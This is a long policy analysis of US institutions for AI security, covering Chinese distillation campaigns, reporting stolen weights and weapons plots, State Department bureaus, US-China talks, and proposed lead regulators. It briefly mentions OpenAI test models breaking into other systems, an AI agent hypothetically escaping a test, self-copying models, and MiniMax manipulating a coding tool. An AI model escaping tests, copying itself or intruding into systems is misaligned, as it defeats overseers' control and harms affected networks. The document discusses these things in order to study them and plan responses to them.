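Better security for model weights does little against distillation, because the companies copying a model use it as customers. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes how Chinese companies buy access through resellers called "transfer stations", which get around geographic bans and make the customer hard to trace. They also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. If a provider blocks one path, the companies' software switches to another. MiniMax, one of the six companies named, tried to trick Anthropic's programming tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

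The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025, although neither had been released by then. This is probably careless drafting rather than a reason to dismiss the findings, since OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations earlier in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

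China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry is right that developers everywhere use distillation, but that doesn't answer the charge that these companies used false accounts to evade bans.

A developer that catches someone copying its model has no single office to report it to. The three agencies advise American companies to watch for new accounts that immediately run at full capacity, to give suspected copiers subtly worse answers, and to share information with cloud providers and resellers. Of the three, only the FBI can open a criminal case. Prosecutors would probably need to prove fraud or theft of trade secrets, not just a breach of the terms of use, and most of the suspects live in China. The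 Commerce and Treasury departments can restrict a company's trade or freeze its assets, but only after they learn about the copying.

In April 2026 the White House promised to share intelligence with AI developers and look for ways to hold foreign actors accountable for copying their models, according to RTTNews' *Concerns Raised Over AI Model Theft Campaigns Linked To China*. Seven months later, the House Homeland Security Committee was still recommending that the government penalize those actors.

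In some cases of copying, the developer may have nothing to report. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that a rival can buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to stop than a direct copying campaign.

The FBI seems the best place to receive complaints, because it has investigators and offices across the country. It should pass them to Commerce within days, since a trade restriction is much more likely than an arrest.

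### When someone uses AI to plan an attack

In the earlier example, a graduate student asks Heron for help growing a dangerous virus. The company's monitoring flags the conversation, and an employee finds it alarming. The company can close the account in minutes, but it can't search the student's refrigerator for the virus.

If a student used AI to try to turn a virus into a weapon, the FBI could act with a warrant before any attack, because attempting to make a biological or chemical weapon is already a federal crime. The use of AI doesn't change who is in charge. The CDC would help identify the virus and work out whether anyone had been exposed. If the student released it, the Department of Health and Human Services would lead the federal medical response, while state and local health officials would issue most quarantine orders. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) would coordinate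 supplies and other federal help, usually after a governor asked for it. FEMA also inherited some of the training and grants of Homeland Security's former weapons office.

All of this depends on someone telling the FBI. As of late 2026, no federal law specifically requires an AI company to report a customer who seems to be planning an attack, and no federal office exists mainly to receive such reports. A company would probably call an FBI contact or use the bureau's general channels. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a cyber advisory reposted by the American Hospital Association, directs people to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center or a local field office. It asks them to report the number of people affected and the type of equipment used, details that are more useful for describing a cyberattack on a hospital than a customer's worrying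 conversation with an AI model.

Federal privacy law lets communications companies disclose a customer's messages in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, though it isn't settled how fully that law applies to chatbots. Either way, the company decides whether to alert the authorities. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a Canadian user over conversations about gun violence, but decided the case didn't meet its threshold for telling the police. The following February, that person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. An earlier warning might not have prevented the killings, but it would have let the police assess the threat themselves.

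Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a legal duty to report AI incidents, drawing on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and the life sciences. Banks already have a similar duty to report suspicious transactions. The main danger is too many reports. Banks file millions a year to avoid punishment for missing one, and an AI company with the same incentive might report thousands of innocent biology students. A narrower duty would apply only when a trained employee had reviewed a conversation and concluded that the user was probably trying to make a weapon.

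### A missing source and a missing model

If a firm that inspects welds in Michigan discovers that a thief has stolen a device containing radioactive iridium from its storeroom, it must call the local police immediately and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within four hours. The NRC alerts the FBI and other agencies, and a national database already holds the source's serial number. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) can send people with radiation detectors to help search. The NRC can also inspect the firm, order it to improve its storeroom, or suspend its licence.

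The same morning in California, an engineer at Heron's developer notices that a server sent a very large file to an unknown address over the weekend. The file could be the model's weights or a misdirected backup. The company's lawyers want to know which before they call anyone, and finding out could take weeks.

Several laws come close to setting a deadline:

- A 2022 statute tells CISA to require companies in critical industries to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. CISA was still writing the detailed rule in early 2026.
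- Defence contractors have 72 hours to report a breach, but only if it affects the department's sensitive information or the systems that hold it.
- California's frontier AI law gives large developers 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Stolen weights count only if the theft results in death or injury.
- The European Union's code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, calls for a report to EU officials within five days of a serious breach such as stolen weights.

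The company might therefore have to tell the EU about a theft that it could lawfully keep from the US government. In April 2026, senators wrote to nine AI companies asking, among other things, whether they had policies for notifying the government of security threats (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Nuclear plants are already legally required to report such threats.

If a company reports the theft of its model weights to the FBI, agents can seek a warrant for the server that received the file. The trail may lead through hijacked home routers, which Chinese hackers increasingly use to hide, and Lawfare notes that governments have an opportunity to disrupt such networks. The NSA may recognise the intruder. But no agency has a clear power to make the company disconnect its servers or fix the weakness the thief used.

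| | Stolen radioactive source | Suspected theft of Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hear first | Local police, immediately | Nobody |
| Federal deadline | Four hours, to the NRC | None that clearly applies |
| Who investigates | FBI and police, with NNSA's detectors | FBI, if the company or another agency tells it |
| Who can order better security | NRC | Nobody |
| Does recovery end the danger? | Usually | No, because copies may remain |

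The missing deadline would be the easiest gap to close. Congress could require a developer to call the FBI within 24 hours of reasonably suspecting that someone has taken its weights. The same office could take reports of weapons plots, so that employees would have only one number to remember. False alarms would take up some of the FBI's time, but there shouldn't be many, because a few developers hold most of the weights that matter.

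The FBI would then have to tell the right people. Other developers need to know how the thief got in, since they may have the same weakness. Companies that sell DNA and hospitals that run vulnerable computers need to know what Heron can do, and CAISI may already have tested this. CISA could warn the hospitals, but no one has the job of warning the DNA companies, and Heron's developer has good commercial reasons to keep quiet.

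## Who should deal with other governments

If a thief sends Heron's weights to a server abroad, the FBI needs another government's help to reach them. The US government also can't order a Chinese company to withhold a model, so it has to persuade or pressure the company's government. The State Department normally handles this diplomacy. As of late 2026, three of its bureaus could claim responsibility for the AI part, but the treasury secretary was conducting the most important talks.

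### Three bureaus at the State Department

The Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation, which came out of the 2025 merger, oversees the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and works against smuggling and technology theft. DiNanno told senators that the bureau had made more than 100 formal approaches to other governments to stop shipments that could contribute to illicit missiles, and that visa refusals meant to protect sensitive American technology had more than doubled in 2025, mostly for Chinese nationals. This experience could help the bureau keep spies out of AI companies, but it has no similar way to stop people from downloading a model.

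State publicly launched the newer Bureau of Emerging Threats in March 2026 under Anny Vu, a career diplomat who reports to DiNanno, according to Computer Weekly's *US government launches Bureau of Emerging Threats*. Jacobs's *State Department Launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* lists its five offices, which cover cybersecurity, critical infrastructure security, disruptive technology, space security and threat assessment. None deals only with AI, which presumably falls mostly to the disruptive technology office.

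DiNanno called the bureau's remit "unbounded in terms of domain". The bureau leads the State Department's response to AI-related national security threats, which includes promoting American AI security as the international standard and "imposing costs" on adversaries who misuse AI. DiNanno cited a concrete result from the bureau's work on space, an inspection of a Chinese station in Antarctica, but none from its work on AI. That may only be because the bureau was so new. At the launch, State didn't disclose the bureau's budget or staffing, or explain how it would work with CISA and the NSA.

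Two security specialists who spoke to Computer Weekly doubted that diplomats could keep up with technical threats. One expected the bureau to produce sanctions and treaties rather than repairs, but this is a weak criticism of a diplomatic office, since CISA can advise on repairs. The concern about speed is more serious, because a warning to allies about a dangerous model could be out of date by the time several offices approve its wording.

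The third bureau, for Cyberspace and Digital Policy, handles matters such as internet standards and cooperation against hackers. Congress wrote its duties into a defence law for fiscal year 2023. Its head used to report to the deputy secretary of state, but the 2025 plan moved the bureau under the official in charge of economic growth. Chris Painter, a former top cyber diplomat, told the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive that hard security issues would probably get less attention there, and that dividing the work between two chains of command would lead to turf battles.

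The U.S. House bill *H. R. 5247* (2025), which Representative Keith Self introduced that September, would put much of this division into law. It would require the State Department to have both a nonproliferation bureau and an emerging threats bureau. The nonproliferation bureau would handle verification and compliance with arms control agreements. The head of the emerging threats bureau would advise the secretary on "engineered bioweapons", autonomous weapons and new uses of AI, among other things, and work to reduce threats from military uses of AI.

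The bill would make the new bureau harder to abolish, but it wouldn't settle who leads on AI. It would explicitly put the bureau's head in charge of diplomatic engagement on quantum technology and on security in space, under the sea and at the poles, but it has no similar provision for AI. The under secretary would still decide most of what each bureau does, which is useful when technology changes quickly but leaves much open to dispute.

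### A weapons plot and a stolen model

Suppose an extremist group in Southeast Asia downloads a Chinese model, uses it to learn how to grow a dangerous bacterium, and orders a fermenter from a German firm. If an American intelligence agency notices, the United States needs the local police to search the group's flat and the German government to stop the delivery.

The nonproliferation bureau should lead, because its staff know what such equipment can do and already ask governments to stop shipments. The Bureau of Counterterrorism, which also reports to DiNanno, trains foreign police and could help with the search. The Bureau of Emerging Threats could explain what the model contributed and advise whether to raise it with Beijing.

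But Emerging Threats could also claim the whole case. Officials named foreign terrorist organisations as one of its priorities, according to ABC News' *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others*. Under H.R. 5247, its claim might depend on whether the group had altered the bacterium or was using a natural strain, and nobody may know that until a laboratory examines it. A better rule would have the nonproliferation bureau lead whenever someone seeks a biological weapon, whatever tools they use.

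Now suppose a foreign intelligence service has stolen Heron's weights. Emerging Threats should lead this time. It could organise a joint accusation with allies, ask the countries where copies have turned up to seize the servers, and press Treasury and Commerce for penalties. The nonproliferation bureau would need to know quickly if the thief's government also had a biological weapons programme, since Heron could help that programme.

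The cyber bureau has a claim too, because the theft was a hack. This overlap is more awkward than the one between the nonproliferation and emerging threats bureaus. DiNanno can settle a dispute between those two quickly, but the cyber bureau reports to a different under secretary, so a disagreement with it might have to go to the deputy secretary or to Rubio. State could avoid this by deciding in advance that Emerging Threats handles thefts of AI models and the cyber bureau handles the wider rules on hacking.

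### Treasury's talks with China

How the State Department divides its work matters less if another department does the negotiating. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a channel through which it and China could notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent had just met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, for talks that also covered tariffs, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). The two governments agreed to the channel at a summit in Washington that week, along with faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said a wider "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

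Bessent described the dialogue's agenda on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in charge of them. After the presidents met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved. He also said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

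There are good reasons to use Treasury. Bessent already negotiates with a senior Chinese official and evidently has the president's confidence, which a new bureau at State would take years to earn. The executive order of June 2026 also gave the treasury secretary a part in designing tests of AI hacking skills. But Treasury knows much less than State about verifying promises on weapons. Combining AI with trade also tempts negotiators to exchange a safety measure for a tariff cut, or the reverse.

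Commerce also has a large part in the relationship with China. It tightened China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent afterwards played down earlier differences with Lutnick over chip restrictions. Because Commerce controls that access, a negotiator from another department can't promise much about chips.

The incident channel needs permanent staff more than it needs a cabinet secretary. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements didn't explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The State Department could probably host it. Since 1988 it has run a round-the-clock centre that exchanges notices about missiles and other weapons with Moscow, and in 2013 the two governments agreed to use the centre for cyber incidents too. The person on duty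 could pass a Chinese warning to CAISI and the NSA within minutes. The channel would be no use for accusing China of stealing Heron, but it could help if an AI agent escaped from a test in one country and began attacking computers in the other.

Governments also need to be careful when comparing tests, because the questions used to check whether a model can help with a biological weapon reveal which steps the people who wrote them think are hard. The two sides could discuss how to run a test without exchanging the questions.

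State has meanwhile been campaigning against Chinese models. In an April 2026 cable, it ordered its diplomats to warn other governments about models distilled from American ones (Satter 2026, Reuters). The cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. State also sent a formal protest to Beijing. Lawfare compared the wider American response to measures that had failed during 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft.

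Washington also created a problem for the campaign. In June, Commerce cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models. By July, Rubio was sending diplomats talking points against the idea that the United States had a "kill switch" for its technology, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back on American tech*. A government has reason to hesitate over an American model that Washington might switch off when it could choose a free Chinese one that it can keep. Commerce should therefore consult State, if there is time, before restricting a model that allies use.

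### Using AI to check the biological weapons treaty

President Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. The nonproliferation bureau is responsible for this effort, but DiNanno did not describe a design for the system in his testimony.

One plausible system would compare satellite images, equipment sales, scientific papers and countries' own declarations, and flag laboratories that don't fit. Computers can process far more of this material than the few people who do this work now, so the idea is worth trying. The difficulty would be separating the real cases from the false alarms. If the world has 10,000 laboratories and factories worth watching, and five of them hide weapons work, a system that catches four of the five and wrongly flags 2% of the innocent ones will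 produce about 204 suspects, 200 of them innocent.

Somebody then has to visit the suspicious laboratories, but the treaty has no inspectors. A member can complain to the UN Security Council, but China, Russia or the United States could veto any action. Countries would also distrust a system that only Americans could examine. Publishing the system would let everybody check how it works, but a government with a secret programme could then use it to practise until its laboratories no longer looked suspicious.

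AI could still help people decide where to look, which might make a future inspectorate cheaper, but it doesn't replace an agreement to let inspectors in. An earlier proposal looks easier to carry out. In 2024, the State Department's advisory board urged the department to lead partners in preparing for misuse of AI in biology and to promote the security of DNA synthesis among allies (Edwards, 2024, *Secretary of State’s Advisory Board Considers Potential Impact of AI*). American diplomats would be more persuasive on this if their government had finished its own policy on screening DNA orders.

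### What Britain and the European Union can require

Britain's AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry. When the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, it also announced that AISI would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, and run a team on criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

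Britain's AISI is close to the testing hub that would suit the United States. But the British government set it up without legal power to demand a model, so it has relied on companies' cooperation. Companies have cooperated a lot, partly because AISI's testers are good and companies learn from them.

The European Commission's AI Office has the opposite strengths. It enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has it. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Under the accompanying code of practice, signatories must always assess four dangers, including CBRN risk. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must comply with the law in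 some other way.

| | CAISI (US) | AISI (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it demand documents? | No | No | Yes |
| Can it demand access to a model? | No | No | Yes, to check compliance or investigate systemic risk |
| Can it restrict a model? | No, though Commerce may restrict exports | No | The Commission can order restrictions or a withdrawal from the EU market |
| Can it fine a developer? | No | No | The Commission can, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
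| Where does its weapons knowledge come from? | Other federal agencies | Defence and interior ministries | Outside contractors and member states |

The Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so it is too early to judge how well they work. The AI Office has no intelligence service or weapons laboratories of its own, because national security remains the responsibility of the member states. In 2025 it advertised for contractors to help it assess CBRN and other risks. A company might have to give the Office a model that the Office doesn't yet know how to test for nuclear knowledge.

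The EU's rules have one advantage over American export controls, which is that they apply to any company that puts a model on the European market, including a Chinese company that publishes its weights. The Commission couldn't retrieve copies that people had already downloaded, but it could fine a company that had skipped the required tests, and a company that wants European customers would have some reason to comply.

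Washington could gain from working with both Britain and the EU's AI Office. Britain can share secret findings about weapons through existing intelligence ties, which the AI Office mostly can't. The AI Office may learn about a serious incident at an American company before any US agency does. Working with Brussels is harder, because Lutnick told CAISI in 2025 to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. CAISI's scientists can compare tests with European colleagues, but the State Department should handle legal arguments so that a dispute over fines doesn't end the technical work.

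### What an AI inspectorate could copy

People have proposed an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA since at least 2023, when OpenAI's leaders suggested one. Countries accept IAEA inspections in return for help with civil nuclear technology. The United States could offer a similar bargain by selling advanced chips more freely to countries that allow checks on their large data centres. Inspectors could count the chips and perhaps confirm roughly how much computing a site had used for training.

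Before 1991, IAEA inspectors mostly checked the sites that countries had declared, and they missed much of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. The agency then developed an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but countries can choose whether to sign it. An AI agency that visited only declared data centres could miss secret ones in the same way.

Checking for model weights would be much harder than checking for uranium. An IAEA inspector can wipe a wall with a cloth and find particles from work done years earlier, but a computer that once held Heron might show no trace of it a day after someone erased it. An agency could monitor the largest models while they are being built, but it couldn't track where they go once finished.

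The OPCW's way of using laboratories would be easier to copy. It sends disputed samples to at least two laboratories in different countries, chosen from a list. To stay on the list, laboratories must keep passing tests in which they identify chemicals hidden in a sample. Governments could check AI testers similarly by training a harmless but secret ability into a model and seeing which testers find it. A government would then have some basis for trusting a foreign tester's result.

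The chemical treaty's definition is also useful because it covers any toxic chemical that somebody intends to use as a weapon, even if the chemical isn't on a list, so it covers new inventions. The lists change slowly. Members first added Novichok nerve agents in November 2019, about 20 months after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury. A list of dangerous AI models would be of little use if it took that long to update.

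### The network of testing institutes

The closest thing to an international AI body is a network of government testers. Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

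The members share methods and run joint tests. In one exercise they tested the same models in several languages, and in another they tested AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. An early exercise showed that small differences in how testers set up a model can change its score. This work is necessary if a developer is ever to submit a model once and have several governments accept the result.

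The network has no treaty and can't inspect a company or order anyone to submit a model. It is also a poor place to share weapons secrets, because its members don't all share classified information. Testing models for nuclear risks, and the most sensitive testing for biological risks, would have to stay within a smaller group such as the United States and Britain. CAISI is the natural American representative because the discussions are technical. The State Department would join when members want a political commitment.

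China was not among the founding members, although its companies publish the strongest open-weight models. Adding China would make the network more useful for agreeing on common tests, but members might share less with one another. The Treasury-led dialogue gives American and Chinese testers a separate place to meet, if Bessent brings some of them.

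## Which body should lead

By late 2026, the NSA was deciding which models were unusually good at hacking, Commerce had shut down two models and then let them return, and Treasury was negotiating with China. Members of Congress had trouble working out who was in charge. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026), senators asked the administration which agencies and officials judged a model's risk and decided on its release, and listed seven bodies that might be involved.

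Politicians and researchers have suggested four possible leaders: a White House coordinator, a new regulator in the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, and an agency built from scratch.

### A coordinator in the White House

For now, the coordinator is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Clayton in charge. It will coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI while protecting Americans' interests, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It is also supposed to consult consumers, religious groups, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

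Clayton's three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defence and treasury secretaries, and David Sacks. The group has 120 days, or until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for, so Trump appointed a coordinator before those responsibilities were settled.

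The announcement, as ABC News reported it, gave the Force no legal power over companies, and a president can't create such a power in a social media post. Its members have powers of their own. Ferguson's commission can sue a company for deceiving consumers, which might include breaking a public promise about safety. The defence secretary can end contracts, and the treasury secretary can freeze a foreign copier's assets. But none of these powers is designed to stop an American company from releasing a dangerous model. Clayton would probably have to ask Commerce for another export control letter to do that.

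The Force's first visible work was on a voluntary accord that Trump had signed with six companies on 29 September. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. The accord contained four commitments and no dates. On 3 December the Force met the companies, and the White House published a schedule, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

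| Date | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish its schedule for introducing technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors check whether it is keeping its promises |

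The promises are still voluntary, and Stan points out that no date is set for the auditors to finish. The order of the dates is also odd, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has any standards for the auditor to check, and it will write those standards itself. Microsoft, which agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, isn't among the six. Still, within two months of its creation, the Force got six rival companies to accept common dates, while Congress had not passed any of the main AI safety bills.

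Speed is a good reason for the White House to lead. When OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request, it had permission for a broad launch by 8 July, less than two weeks later, according to reporting quoted by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The White House can also settle arguments between agencies that can't overrule each other, because the president can overrule both. Suppose that Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, finds a flaw in software that both American hospitals and a foreign army use. The NSA might want to keep the flaw secret so that it can spy on the army, while CISA would want the hospitals to fix it.

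The main weakness is that outsiders can't predict what the White House will decide. In August, the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) called the administration's oversight of frontier models unpredictable and its standards opaque. The think tank Third Way, in *Check Before Launch*, describes the result as ad hoc governance, in which the White House has the last word on releases through executive orders and export controls. If a White House aide tells a company to delay a release, the company has no published rule to cite and no obvious way to appeal, and its rivals can lobby the same aide. The next president could also end the arrangement, as presidents have done with earlier White House coordinators.

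Clayton's main job as intelligence director creates a further difficulty, because the agencies Clayton oversees often gain from secrecy about software flaws and rarely have to explain a decision to the businesses it affects. The director's office also closed its own centre on weapons of mass destruction in 2026, so it can offer less help on weapons than its title suggests. An intelligence chief can, however, find out which foreign services are trying to steal Heron, and Clayton has run a civilian regulator before, as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

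The Force also doesn't separate promoting AI from policing it. Trump's announcement put American leadership in the technology first, and Kupor came to government from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. The members may still take dangers seriously, but a warning about Heron would go to people who are also supposed to help Heron's developer beat its foreign competitors.

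### A regulator in the Commerce Department

Most of the recent bills in Congress would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, which already contains CAISI and the export licensing office. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three of them. Each would set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones:

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
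|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) |
| Who evaluates models | Private verification organisations | Private verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who could block a model | The government, through Commerce | The government, through Commerce | The commerce secretary |
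| Approval before release | No general requirement | Required | Models must meet federal standards, and the secretary can block a release |
| Effect on stronger state laws | Leaves them in force | Leaves them in force | Leaves them in force |

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, led the July 2026 version with Lori Trahan, but he isn't formally on the revised bill. The July version would have created an under secretary of commerce for AI security to license private verifiers. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), it also would have required developers to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the under secretary about critical safety incidents. The penalty for a violation would have been up to $1 million a day.

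Supporters of private verification argue that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea, said in a statement republished by Capitol Releases that competing verifiers accountable for real-world results would work better. This could help with the shortage of government testers. But a private verifier without a security clearance couldn't check whether Heron can explain how to design a nuclear weapon, so the regulator would still need NNSA. Verifiers that depend on developers for business may also hesitate to fail them. To guard against this, the July bill directed the under secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest.

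The under secretary would have had many other rules to write. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, lists them, including minimum requirements for companies' safety plans and for the verifiers' assessments. The bill introduced this official in its list of definitions, as an appointee of the commerce secretary. An official with so many duties and no separate Senate confirmation might find it hard to resist a secretary who wanted a popular model released quickly.

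The MONITOR Act, which Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, is stricter because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That could be an improvement for developers, because a law can specify who decides and on what grounds.

The SAFE AI Act would have the government itself test models, both before a company uses them internally and before release. That would cover cases like OpenAI's test models, which broke into other systems before they were released. Developers would also be liable when their models' unintended actions affect other people. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argues that "no industry gets to police itself", and the sponsors promise civil penalties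 and an emergency power to stop a model.

The draft covers much more than proliferation. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require people to oversee the models' development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. In June 2026, an open-weight model matched four-month-old closed models on some hacking tasks, so the rules could arrive several model generations late.

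All three bills leave stronger state laws alone, which is new. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. That version grew out of an even broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues instead that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing and that a federal law must replace it.

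Londono has a point about cost, since a developer can't easily make one Heron for California and another for Texas. But state law is also a backup in case the lead federal body does little. If Congress overrode the states now, it would give up that backup before a federal regulator even exists, so it makes sense to wait until the regulator has shown it can do the job.

Anthropic has circulated a weaker proposal, which Politico published on 16 October. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, it would apply only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would effectively make Commerce the only agency able to stop a model. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that the government would first have to convince a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators wouldn't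 need a licence, and the law would override some state rules. Anthropic said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft puts the company's business interests ahead of safety and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic does have an interest in the matter. It lost access to its own products in June because of a letter that contained no technical evidence, so it is reasonable for it to ask that a judge review the evidence. Requiring the danger to be imminent is much harder to defend, especially for an open release. If Heron's developer plans to publish the weights on Friday, the government may have strong evidence that Heron helps people grow viruses but no evidence that anyone is about to do so, and by the time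 it has both, the weights will have spread widely.

The case for Commerce is mostly practical. Its testers already know the developers, its export office has investigators, and it is a civilian department whose secretary regularly testifies to Congress. All three bills would therefore take the lead role away from the intelligence agencies, though Congress would still have to decide whether the NSA's director keeps the role that Executive Order 14409 created.

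Commerce's main weakness is that it exists largely to help American business. In 2025, for example, Lutnick told CAISI to guard against burdensome foreign rules. This mission could make the department too lenient, but inconsistency may be the bigger risk, since in June 2026 it forced a leading American developer to withdraw its newest products. A secretary who favors some companies over others can use safety powers to help them.

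Letting other departments appeal Commerce's decisions, as they do in export licensing, would only partly solve the problem, because they can't easily appeal if Commerce never looks at a model.

### The Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would give the job to the Energy Department. Their September 2025 bill would bar developers from releasing an advanced AI system commercially until it met safety criteria set by a department-run programme, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the abandoned rule on exporting model weights. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the department would have 90 days to start the programme, and developers that didn't comply would be fined at least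 $1 million a day.

The senators also meant the programme as research for a permanent system, so the Department of Energy might lead only temporarily. The stated purpose of U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is to give Congress data and lessons from real tests before it decides how to regulate AI. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, based on what it had learned about matters such as weapons uses and models that copy themselves. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes that the options include licensing, a new agency and even nationalisation. MIRI, a research institute that thinks superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, welcomes the bill for taking that danger seriously.

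The national laboratories are the best reason to choose the Department of Energy. They have nuclear weapons experts, chemists and biologists, as well as computers on which they can lawfully test a model's answers against real weapons secrets. A secretary of energy could order one of the department's laboratories to make a busy virologist available, while CAISI can only request it.

However, the timetable looks unrealistic. NNSA and Anthropic worked together for a year before they built their nuclear classifier, which covered one danger at one willing company. Under the bill, the Energy Department would have three months to organise tests for many dangers, and sales of every covered model would depend on the results. If the department fell behind, it would either delay harmless products or rush the tests, as the companies would press it to do.

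The Energy Department would also be less suited to lead on hacking, the clearest danger so far. Its laboratories have good computer security researchers, but the NSA knows more about how foreign governments attack. The department would need the NSA's help while remaining in charge, and the NSA might dislike that arrangement.

Putting Energy in charge would keep the lead outside the intelligence agencies, although a department that builds nuclear weapons also has strong habits of secrecy. The promotion problem would partly remain. In November 2025 Trump ordered the department to run the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research, and several leading developers have since agreed to take part. Energy has also offered land at its sites for AI data centres. An official who held back Heron might therefore be holding back a partner's product, much as an Atomic Energy Commission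 official could once delay a reactor the commission was supposed to promote.

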